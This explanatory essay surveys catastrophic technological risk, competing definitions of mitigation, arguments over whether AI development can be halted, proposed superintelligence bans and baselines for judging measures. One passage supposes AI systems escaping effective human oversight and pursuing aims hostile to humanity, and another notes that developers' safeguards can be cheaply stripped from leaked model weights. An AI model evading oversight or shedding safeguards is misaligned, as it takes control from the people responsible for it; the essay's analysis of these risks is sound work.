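# What it means to address a catastrophic technological risk that cannot be stopped outright

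## What a catastrophic technological risk is, and what different fields call mitigation

A catastrophic technological risk is the possibility that a technology will cause harm on a very large scale, such as the deaths of millions of people. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. Some technologies of this kind have so many developers that no single government or company can stop the work, so anyone who wants to address the risk has to do it by other means. Most fields that deal with large dangers call this mitigation, but they disagree on what the word covers.

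An AI system that finds flaws in software is a dual-use technology, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A company can use it to repair weak points in its own programs before anyone abuses them, but a terrorist group can use it to find ways into the same programs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes small groups attacking critical infrastructure with the help of AI, and lists AI that detects and patches flaws among the defences. Restricting the system with a filter that refuses attackers' questions is likely to block defenders' questions too. The paper describes the same difficulty in biology, where removing a model's knowledge of viruses might hinder bioterrorists but also students and scientists who fight disease.

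The system is also unlikely to stay with whoever builds it first. The spread of a technology from its first developers to many users is called diffusion. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, according to another estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Leaks can speed up diffusion. Meta's model Llama appeared online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. A small team that has a model's trained parameters can often remove the developer's safeguards cheaply. These figures are a few years old and concern language models in general, but there is no reason a system that finds software flaws would be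 exempt from the same fall in cost.

### The parts of a risk

Disaster researchers divide a risk into components before deciding how to address it. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), uses three. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people and assets where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make them more easily harmed. A strong earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard without exposure. If the same earthquake struck under a city, exposure would be high, but well-braced buildings would make the city much less vulnerable.

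In the software case, the hazard is an attack with the flaw-finding system. The exposure consists of the hospitals, power stations and banks that run the flawed program on machines an attacker can reach. The vulnerability includes the unrepaired flaw, and it includes a hospital's lack of a generator. (Security engineers commonly use the word for the flaw alone, which is much narrower.)

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, write the relation as a product:

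Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The three quantities have no agreed units, so the formula is best read as showing that the risk disappears if any one of them falls to zero. Liu and colleagues use it to argue that research on extreme risks has focused too much on hazards. A society can also collapse slowly, through failing institutions or distrust of authority, and they think such "boring apocalypses" may be the more common kind, though this is conjecture. They sort vulnerabilities by origin, from those inherent in being human to those created deliberately. Even if they are wrong about which kind of collapse is more common, a planner who cannot remove a hazard can still work on the other two factors.

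The size of a risk depends on its probability, which is the chance from 0 to 1 that the event happens, and its severity, which is how bad the harm is if it does. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), the Indian edition of the international risk management vocabulary, uses "consequence" as its nearest word to severity and describes the level of a risk as a combination of consequence and likelihood. Combining the two can hide how much the possible disasters differ in size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of attack has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100,000 people and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million. Each comes to 10,000 expected deaths, but a country with enough hospitals and rescue services for the smaller disaster may have far too few for the larger one.

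The number of deaths that makes an event a catastrophe is a matter of convention. Stauffer and colleagues use "global catastrophic risk" only for events that could kill at least 10% of the world's population (some 800 million people today) or change humanity's future course, while leaving recovery possible. They acknowledge that the 10% threshold is arbitrary and note that other researchers have proposed 25%. COVID-19 was a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but its estimated 6 to 20 million deaths were around 0.1% of humanity, about a hundredth of the 10% threshold.

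Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether humanity can recover. Stauffer and colleagues count extinction and the irreversible collapse of society worldwide as existential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition, which Liu and colleagues quote, also includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, even if people survive.

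An attack that blacks out a country for weeks could kill many people, but engineers would restart the grid afterwards, and they can prepare by practising the restart. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a different danger, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody can effectively oversee them. They write that this loss of control could be existential if the systems pursue aims incompatible with human ones. If it led to extinction, nobody would be left to carry out a recovery plan.

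### From development to harm

Hazard, exposure and vulnerability describe a risk at one moment. Laying out the events in order helps show where somebody could intervene, and Bernardi and colleagues do this with a chain of five stages. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages written for a particular victim.

In the development stage, a company builds a general-purpose AI model that can write convincing text. In the diffusion stage, the model becomes available to various users. In the use stage, one of those users, a cybercriminal, has the model write spear-phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if an employee falls for a message and the criminal gets into the company's files. In the final stage, impact, the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses,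 and people die as a result.

A measure can break the chain before any of the five stages. The table lists one measure per stage for the flaw-finding system.

| Stage | What happens | A measure that acts before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a system that finds software flaws | The company leaves that ability out, or trains the system to refuse risky requests |
| Diffusion | Many people gain access to the system | The company releases it in steps, or only through an online service that it controls |
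| Use | A terrorist group searches a grid operator's software for flaws | States cooperate to track and prosecute such groups |
| Initial harm | The group breaks in and shuts down the grid | The operator finds and repairs the flaws first |
| Impact | Patients die in hospitals without power | Hospitals install backup generators |

Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two stages capability-modifying, because they change which AI capabilities exist or who has them. They call measures at later stages adaptation, and divide these by stage into avoidance, defence and remedy. A measure counts as adaptation if it reduces expected harm even when the existing capabilities and their spread stay the same. A generator meets this test, but a slower release does not, because it works by changing how far capabilities spread.

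It is not always obvious where a measure belongs on the chain. Prison sentences come after the crime, but they act mainly before the harmful use, by deterring people. Some measures act at several points. If AI systems gradually take over decisions, there may be no single user whose action starts the harm, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that analysts could divide the same events into stages in various equally valid ways. The chain is still adequate for locating measures.

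### Four official vocabularies

For disaster planners, mitigation applies late in the chain from hazard to harm. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017), an entry in the United Nations' agreed glossary, defines it as the "lessening or minimizing of the adverse impacts of a hazardous event." The definition reflects experience with floods and earthquakes, which people often cannot prevent but can make less deadly, for instance by building houses that stay up. The companion term is prevention, which *Key concepts*, a glossary page of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), defines as the intention "to completely avoid potential adverse impacts of hazardous events".

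UNDRR notes beside its own definition of mitigation that in climate policy the word means "the reduction of greenhouse gas emissions that are the source of climate change". A disaster planner would call a sea wall mitigation, but a climate negotiator would call it adaptation, because it adjusts society to warming that still occurs. Climate policy treats mitigation and adaptation as proper responses to the same problem. Bernardi and colleagues, who model their own distinction on this one, cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. Even climate scientists have not settled on one usage. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Hazard Impact) Mitigation* gives a definition from the 2022 glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which mitigation lessens the potential impacts of a hazardous event "through actions that reduce hazard, exposure and vulnerability".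 This definition extends the disaster planners' sense to include reducing the hazard itself.

Corporate risk managers have a wider term, risk treatment. Its home is ISO 31000, the general guideline of the International Organization for Standardization, whose British edition is BSI's *Risk management* (2018). The purpose of treatment there is to choose and carry out "options for addressing risk", and the guideline has seven of them. An organisation may:

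- avoid the risk, by not starting or not continuing the activity that causes it
- take or increase the risk in pursuit of an opportunity
- remove the source of the risk
- change the likelihood
- change the consequences
- share the risk, for example by buying insurance
- retain the risk by informed decision

Giving up the activity is one of the seven entries on the list, which does not include "risk mitigation". The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the companion vocabulary lists that term, along with risk elimination, prevention and reduction, as a name "sometimes" given to treatments of negative consequences.

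The current ISO list is so broad that it is a poor guide to whether a danger to everybody has been reduced. ISO 31000 is a guideline for organisations, and it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so an organisation can treat a risk by moving it somewhere else. A software company that insures itself against lawsuits over its flaw-finding system has shared a risk in the ISO sense, but the patients in the dark hospital are no safer. A company that knowingly keeps the risk has also treated it under the ISO definition. ISO 31000 does tell organisations to consider the views of outsiders whom a risk affects, and a new edition is in preparation.

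In the European Union, mitigation is a legal duty for providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, those "with systemic risk". Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", according to the text in activemind.legal's *Article 55*. These risks may come from developing a model, placing it on the market or using it. The duty therefore covers earlier causes than the UN definition does and later effects than the climate definition does. The article doesn't set a level to which providers must reduce the risk. Providers have had to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it can enforce the duty from 2 August 2026.

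### What is verbal in the disagreement

The hospital generator from the table gets a different label in each vocabulary. A disaster planner would call it mitigation, since it lessens the impact of a blackout. Someone who applies the climate vocabulary to AI must call it adaptation rather than mitigation, because it doesn't change the flaw-finding system or its spread. A risk manager at the hospital would file it under changing the consequences, and might or might not call it mitigation. It fits poorly under Article 55. The generator reduces a harm that comes from the use of the model, but the article binds the model's provider, and a hospital's purchase can hardly fulfill the provider's duty.

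If the company decides never to release the system, the labels change. In climate terms, the decision now counts as mitigation because it acts near the source. A disaster planner would more naturally call it prevention, and the company's risk manager may call it avoidance.

Two people could therefore agree on how many lives a generator saves but disagree on whether the hospital has mitigated the risk from AI. They could settle this by specifying the stage at which the generator acts, or by defining mitigation broadly as any action that lowers the probability or severity of harm. The broad definition covers both the generator and the withheld release. The choice of definition matters more when mitigation is a legal duty. A provider that read "mitigate" in the UN sense might claim to comply by limiting the damage after release, but the phrase "including their sources" is a good reason to reject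 that reading.

Other disagreements, including those about a measure's effects, would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders using the most advanced AI systems could repair flaws faster than widely available systems can exploit them. Whether this happens depends on how far the widely available systems lag behind and how quickly operators install the repairs. A measure may also lower one risk and raise another. Liu and colleagues imagine AI surveillance that catches somebody engineering a pandemic but also gives a dictatorship a tool of repression and reveals the position of nuclear forces that a government had thought were hidden. The name given to such a programme does not show whether it raised or lowered the total danger. People who agree on the total may still disagree about whether the residual risk, which remains after all the measures,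 is low enough to accept.

The deepest disagreement is over how much to rely on the later stages of the chain. Bernardi and colleagues argue that control over development and diffusion will weaken as training gets cheaper, and that adaptation will have to do more. They present adaptation as a complement to that control and acknowledge its limits: society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood, AI moves much faster, and some damage may be permanent if a harmful process runs unchecked even for a while. Their argument is strong for blackouts and stolen files, because a society can fail once, repair the damage and do better the next time. It is much weaker for an existential catastrophe, where the measures that act before the impact have to work the first time. People who mainly fear blackouts and people who mainly fear extinction could accept all four official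 definitions and still want to spend money at opposite ends of the chain.

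## What it means to say a technology cannot be stopped

How much to spend at the early end of the chain depends partly on whether anyone can stop a dangerous technology there. People often say of AI, as others have said of earlier technologies, that it cannot be stopped. They may mean any of five things:

- Somebody will invent it sooner or later, whatever anyone does.
- No single government or company can stop it.
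- A large enough coalition could stop it, but no such coalition is likely to form.
- A coalition could stop it only at an unacceptable cost.
- People can delay it but cannot end it.

These claims call for different kinds of evidence. It is easy to establish that once two companies know how to build a system that finds software flaws, neither can stop the technology alone. It is much harder to predict that governments will fail to cooperate, because an election or an accident can change what they want. Whether stopping a technology would mean giving up too much depends on how bad the danger is. A common mistake is to establish one claim and then rely on another, as in "no company can stop this alone, so it is going to happen".

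### The technological completion conjecture

The standard form of the claim that invention is only a matter of time is the technological completion conjecture, named in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Under this conjecture, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" as long as research and development do not effectively cease. Bostrom argues that a neglected technology gets easier to develop as the science around it advances. Better instruments and theory may eventually leave so little work that a tiny effort is enough.

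Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work ever reaches it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues in other fields. For example, they might permanently halt advanced AI while still improving medicines and batteries. Even if the conjecture is true, funding can change which capabilities arrive first, and a society need not use a capability it has obtained.

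In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg illustrates the idea with Leonardo da Vinci, who imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before anyone built a helicopter, and Charles Babbage, who conceived a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of Babbage's machine by 1991, but the precision available in his time would probably have been enough, so the example illustrates delay as well as completion. Sandberg points out that the conjecture is false if taken literally to mean that every possible machine will be built. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever make. He thinks the question that matters is whether an advanced civilisation could achieve any significant capability that it, or some small group within it, wanted.

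That version of the conjecture is worrying enough. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and expensive plants, but this was luck. Sandberg sees no prior reason why a chain reaction could not have worked with household ingredients. Because some future technology may be both deadly and easy to make, he thinks there is good reason to try to prevent the conjecture from coming true.

The conjecture has no deadline, which is a serious weakness in a guide to policy. The helicopter counts as evidence for it, but a machine that nobody has built need not count against it, because someone may still build one. A government that wants to know whether it can prevent a technology for the next thirty years learns very little from the conjecture.

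### The argument from incentives and rivals

People who expect AI development to continue usually give a more practical argument:

1. The technology promises so much wealth or military power that developers have strong incentives to build it.
2. If one developer stops, a rival takes its place.
3. Developers could all agree to stop, but they could not verify that the others had done so.
4. Therefore there will be no halt.

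The governance researcher Matthijs Maas sets out a version of this argument in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), before disputing it.

The incentives to build human-level AI are large. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a US Senate hearing that it would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, though Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, notes that Russell did not explain his evidence. But great value does not guarantee that anybody will pursue a technology. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed some 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939.

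Developers' incentives also depend on what they think will happen to them. Grace shows this with a two-player game that uses invented numbers. A player loses one unit by building the technology. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, but building may destroy everything, in which case both lose ten. If neither builds, both score zero. The table gives one player's average result.

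| Chance that building destroys everything | Build alone | Both build | Refrain while the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

On these payoffs, whatever the rival does, building is the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and refraining is better if it is above 90%. Between those limits, the best choice is to do what the rival does. If destruction counted as a much greater loss than ten units, as extinction surely should, the lower limit would fall towards zero. The upper limit would stay at 90%, because a rival who builds already exposes both players to destruction, and the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. Two players who both understood the danger could therefore do best by refraining together, yet each would have a reason to build if it expected the other to.

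If one AI developer stopped today, rivals would replace it, but this would take time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. In other fields, rivals may never take over. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation crushes such a cluster, it does not usually move abroad. Strict American rules on nuclear power seem to have slowed reactor research worldwide, and countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. Sandberg gives embryonic stem cells as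 a counterexample. After the US government stopped funding most research on them, individual states and private donors paid for it instead.

The claim about verification is too sweeping for today's AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and inspectors can look for installations of that size. A handful of factories make virtually all the high-end chips. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The Soviet Union also signed the ban on biological weapons and went on developing them, but that treaty had no comparable means of enforcement.

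Verifying a halt will probably get harder. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips now would need a single chip after ten and a half years at the slowest rate, or in less than three years at the fastest. AI Impacts points out that a long halt would slow this progress, because money and talent would leave for other industries. The larger difficulty is that a trained model can run on a few chips and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. An agreement made before a dangerous model exists is therefore far easier to check than one made afterwards. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt, but he accepts that methods of monitoring chips still have to advance beyond prototypes.

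The premises imply that halting AI is difficult and gets harder the longer governments wait. The conclusion that there will be no halt also requires the assumption that governments and companies do whatever their incentives favour, and they have not always done so.

### What people have refrained from building

Maas's survey covers technologies that people delayed or gave up, often when many of their contemporaries thought them inevitable. In the best-known case, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Some of the delays had almost absurd causes. For centuries, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because of a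 mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that armies used are better remembered than weapons that were never built. That is plausible, but a list of successes cannot show how often attempts at restraint fail. Sandberg also lists failures. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and failed because code is easy to copy. Recreational drugs are still widely produced and used after decades of efforts to suppress them.

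AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, looks for stricter cases, in which somebody had a large incentive to pursue a technology but resisted it out of concern for other people or for ethical reasons. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter warming, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups inhibits even experiments. Some countries have held back from nuclear power, losing an estimated $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The third case is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that reluctance to run such trials led to 100,000 to a million deaths in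 the COVID-19 pandemic.

The estimates are rough, but even the low ends are large. These cases are good evidence that societies can leave a valuable technology unused for decades, but weaker evidence that anyone can prevent an invention, since engineers know how to build a reactor.

A sceptic will object that most abandoned technologies were bad ones. Weather modification was limited and unreliable when states banned its military use, hardly anybody wants to clone a human being, and nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. If states give up only technologies that do not work, their record does not show whether they would give up one that does.

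Maas agrees that cost or infeasibility explains some of his cases. In others the cause was political instability, infighting between institutions or diplomatic haggling, and in a few it was real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. He adds that hindsight exaggerates infeasibility, because once a state has dropped a weapon, observers tend to assume it would never have worked. His reply shows that infeasibility is not the only thing that stops a technology. However, a few cases are a narrow basis for expecting concern about risk to restrain something as profitable as AI.

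Maas is cautious about applying the history of restraint to AI. Restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no products to sell in the meantime, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. He finds these features weaker or absent in AI. Public dislike of AI may have grown since he wrote in 2022, but AI companies now have many products to sell.

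In Sandberg's own comparison, bans have a more mixed record. They can work when the necessary infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. Training a leading AI model currently requires large, visible infrastructure, but people can copy an existing model cheaply and without being noticed. Sandberg writes that "none of the bans have been watertight", including those that succeeded.

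### The price of a halt

Some opponents of a halt think it is possible but object to what it would take. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who fears that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He thinks that without AI, the chance of death or severe decline in the next hundred years is more than 50%, but that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

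AI Impacts answers with the history of nuclear power. The United States completed no nuclear plant begun after 1978 until 2023. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomic, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who had known in 1978 that this halt was coming might have predicted that a war, an economic collapse or a police state would cause it. Most of the halts that AI Impacts cites lasted about 50 years under ordinary institutions, and it acknowledges that there is much less evidence about a halt of 1,000 years.

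This is a good reply as long as dangerous AI needs a large data centre. If a home computer were enough, regulators would have to watch a great many people, and Belrose's fear would be much more reasonable. Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who want a halt, write that their proposal would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think racing ahead is worse.

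### Proposals to stop

The computer scientist Bill Joy made an early case for giving up dangerous technologies in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He thought no shield against them would work and the only realistic alternative was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", which he called relinquishment. Maas, who quotes him, considers Joy's account of the particular dangers partly outdated but his question still important.

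Grace is more tentative. She complains that people who feared extinction from AI dismissed the idea of slowing it down without examining that idea, and treated any temporary delay as worthless. She also denies that a worldwide slowdown needs a world government. Many countries have held back from genetically altering humans with no explicit agreement between them, and Chinese authorities imprisoned a researcher there who edited the genes of babies.

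Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and argue that if anyone builds it with methods at all like the current ones, humanity will go extinct. Starting from the book, Scher and colleagues have drafted the kind of treaty its argument calls for. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited any training run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1 model had already used about four times that many. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. People could go on using existing AI systems, and the halt might last for decades.

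The draft would also restrict research. Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of a halt, had explained why in an earlier essay that Grace quotes. He argued that if all the powerful actors refrained, this would only postpone the disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)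 also names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Signatories described the demand differently. Russell told The Daily Beast that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures, while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions are defensible because the prohibition has conditions for ending but no end date.

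By September 2026, there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also require companies to suspend work on other advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). Senator Bernie Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

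A bill does not mean that a coalition supports it. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. The UN Secretary-General has asked member states for a common framework with independent oversight by next year, which is much less than a halt.

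Biologists have proposed a narrower refusal. The proteins and DNA of living things are built from molecules that could also exist in a mirror-image form. A mirror bacterium would be a cell made entirely of these reversed molecules, and nobody has made one. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They called on scientists not to create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Under their proposal, other work on mirror-image molecules, some of which may lead to medicines, could continue.

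A ban on mirror cells prohibits one branch of a field and leaves the rest alone. It also comes before any company has a product to defend. A ban on superintelligence would likewise prohibit only one branch, but the boundary is much harder to draw. A cell either consists of mirror molecules or does not, whereas AI systems improve gradually across many abilities, so a regulator would have to decide how much improvement was too much. MIRI's draft substitutes a limit on computing for that decision.

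### Whether belief in inevitability fulfils itself

If governments think a halt is impossible, they will not attempt one, and their belief will then seem correct. Leach looked for this pattern in six US Senate hearings on AI held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach concludes that industry witnesses spread a belief in inevitability and that this belief kept the senators from considering laws to slow AI down.

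The hearings show that the belief was common, but they are weaker evidence of where it came from or what it caused. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have taken the image from Dally. Blumenthal may have been making a sound forecast about Congress, which he knows well.

Grace's game gives a better reason to take the idea seriously. In the middle situation, each player does best by copying the other, so both will refrain if each expects the other to refrain, and both will build if each expects the other to build. Some developers do reason this way. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence because he believed it would happen without him. In 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to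 Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

A change of belief may still not be enough. After the Second World War, the great powers seriously discussed how to avoid a nuclear arms race, and the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes this as a brief period when ambitious proposals became politically possible, though most failed. One lesson researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues draw for AI is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

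The evidence in late 2026 suggests that no single actor can end AI development for good, and that no coalition likely to form will do so. This claim is weaker than inevitability, and it leaves room for partial stops: a country can give up a technology for decades, scientists can refuse to pursue one branch of a field, and developers can pause for a time. The forecast about coalitions is the most likely to need revision, because an agreement between the United States and China with working inspections would overturn it. If training becomes cheap enough to hide before the two countries reach such an agreement, even a partial stop will be much harder to enforce.

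## A test for whether an action lowers the risk

An action addresses a risk if it lowers total expected harm over the period that matters, compared with what would have happened without it. That total includes any risks the action moves or creates. A partial stop can do everything its supporters wanted and still fail this test, for example if researchers take the forbidden work to a country with more careless laboratories.

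Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. An action can therefore pass the test by making a disaster less likely or less deadly, even if the disaster could still happen.

The test has to cover a period long enough to include delayed effects. Suppose a new security system stops most attacks on hospitals, so the hospitals give up their paper records. The system could look good over one year but bad over ten if an attack eventually gets through and nobody can find out which patient needs which drug. A few years may be enough to judge a measure against blackouts, but a measure against extinction has to be judged over as long as humanity might otherwise have lasted.

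The word "total" covers harm to everyone, including harm from the measure itself. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, the legal scholar Wiener (1998) compares regulation to medicine, where "iatrogenic" harm is harm the treatment causes. He distinguishes the target risk, which a measure aims to reduce, from the countervailing risks it increases. Tumney's *Risk versus risk*, a review of a book Wiener edited with John Graham, lists their four types of trade-off, which differ in who suffers the new harm and whether it is the same kind as the old one. The examples in the table are Wiener's.

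| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Offset: a vaccine occasionally causes the disease it should prevent | Substitution: aspirin eases a headache but upsets the stomach |
| Other people | Transfer: removing asbestos protects a building's occupants but exposes the workers | Transformation: banning asbestos prevents cancers but worsens car brakes, and more people die on the roads |

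Airbags show how to apply the test. According to 1997 US figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both kinds passed the test because they saved more people than they killed, but on the passenger side one child died for about every five people saved. Weaker airbags would have killed fewer children but also saved fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that adjusted to the passenger could do better on both counts, which is why Wiener wants regulators to look for new designs as well as weigh existing ones.

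Safety rules can backfire, but these examples don't show that they usually do. Wiener expects that people exaggerate some countervailing risks, and he does not vouch for every example. In *Redistributing Risk*, Whipple warns that a ban may lead people to choose a more hazardous substitute, but he also thinks that many if not most safety measures work without any conspicuous shift of this kind.

### Three baselines

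The definition compares an action with what would have happened without it. People often compare the action instead with a world without the technology or with last year's level of harm, which can reverse the conclusion about whether the action lowers the risk.

In an example with invented numbers, attackers used AI systems that find software flaws to kill 1,000 people last year. The systems are spreading, so without new measures the attackers would kill 1,600 this year. A government pays for automatic software repairs in hospitals and power stations, which lowers the expected number to 1,200. If nobody had ever built the systems, attackers using older methods would have killed 200.

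| Baseline | Deaths at the baseline | Deaths with the programme | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without the technology | 200 | 1,200 | 1,000 more deaths |
| The expected course without the programme | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 fewer deaths |
| Last year's level | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 more deaths |

Only the middle row gives the effect of the programme. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a programme that did harm. If deaths from attacks would have fallen to 700 anyway, a clumsy programme that left 900 would look like progress on last year, although it had caused 200 more deaths.

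Whether climate policy has lowered the risk depends on the comparison. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming* reports that global emissions rose 2.3% in 2024, so the world's climate policies failed if judged against the previous year's emissions. They also fail if judged against a world without fossil fuels, since the planet is warming. They look better against what was expected in 2015, when countries adopted the Paris Agreement and projections put warming this century at 3 to 3.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now projects 2.8°C under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

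Not all of that fall is due to policy. UNEP's latest summary, which the blog Desdemona Despair reposted as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), reports evidence that climate policies are reducing emissions, but also that solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* attributes 0.1°C of one year's improvement to changes in method.

A baseline can also change when nothing in the world has. UNEP used to measure national pledges against a path to 1.5°C that assumed emissions cuts from 2020. Those cuts did not happen, so its 2026 report uses a new path that starts in 2025 and allows warming to exceed 1.5°C for a time. Under the most ambitious version of the pledges, emissions in 2035 would exceed the old path by 25 billion tonnes and the new one by 16 billion. The difference of 9 billion tonnes comes from redrawing the path.

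An action should be judged against what we would expect to happen without it, but nobody can observe that. Wiener writes that three decades of American risk regulation almost surely helped more than they hurt, but concedes in a footnote that this is hard to test because it requires a model of a different history. A company can also abuse the baseline by assuming that its rivals would otherwise do something terrible, which makes almost any action look like an improvement. Company policies on AI often rely on a related comparison, called marginal risk. Publishing the forecast and its evidence before acting is a partial remedy, since it makes the baseline harder to adjust afterwards.

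Sometimes two of the baselines are the same. For example, nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and perhaps nobody will soon, so a laboratory deciding whether to make the first one should compare its plan with a world that has none.

### How annual risks accumulate

A small annual risk becomes a large total risk if it lasts long enough. If the annual risk is a constant p, the chance of getting through n years without the catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, because humanity has to survive every year. This formula fits a danger that persists (a state risk) better than one that people pass through once (a transition risk). The table gives the chance of survival for five invented cases.

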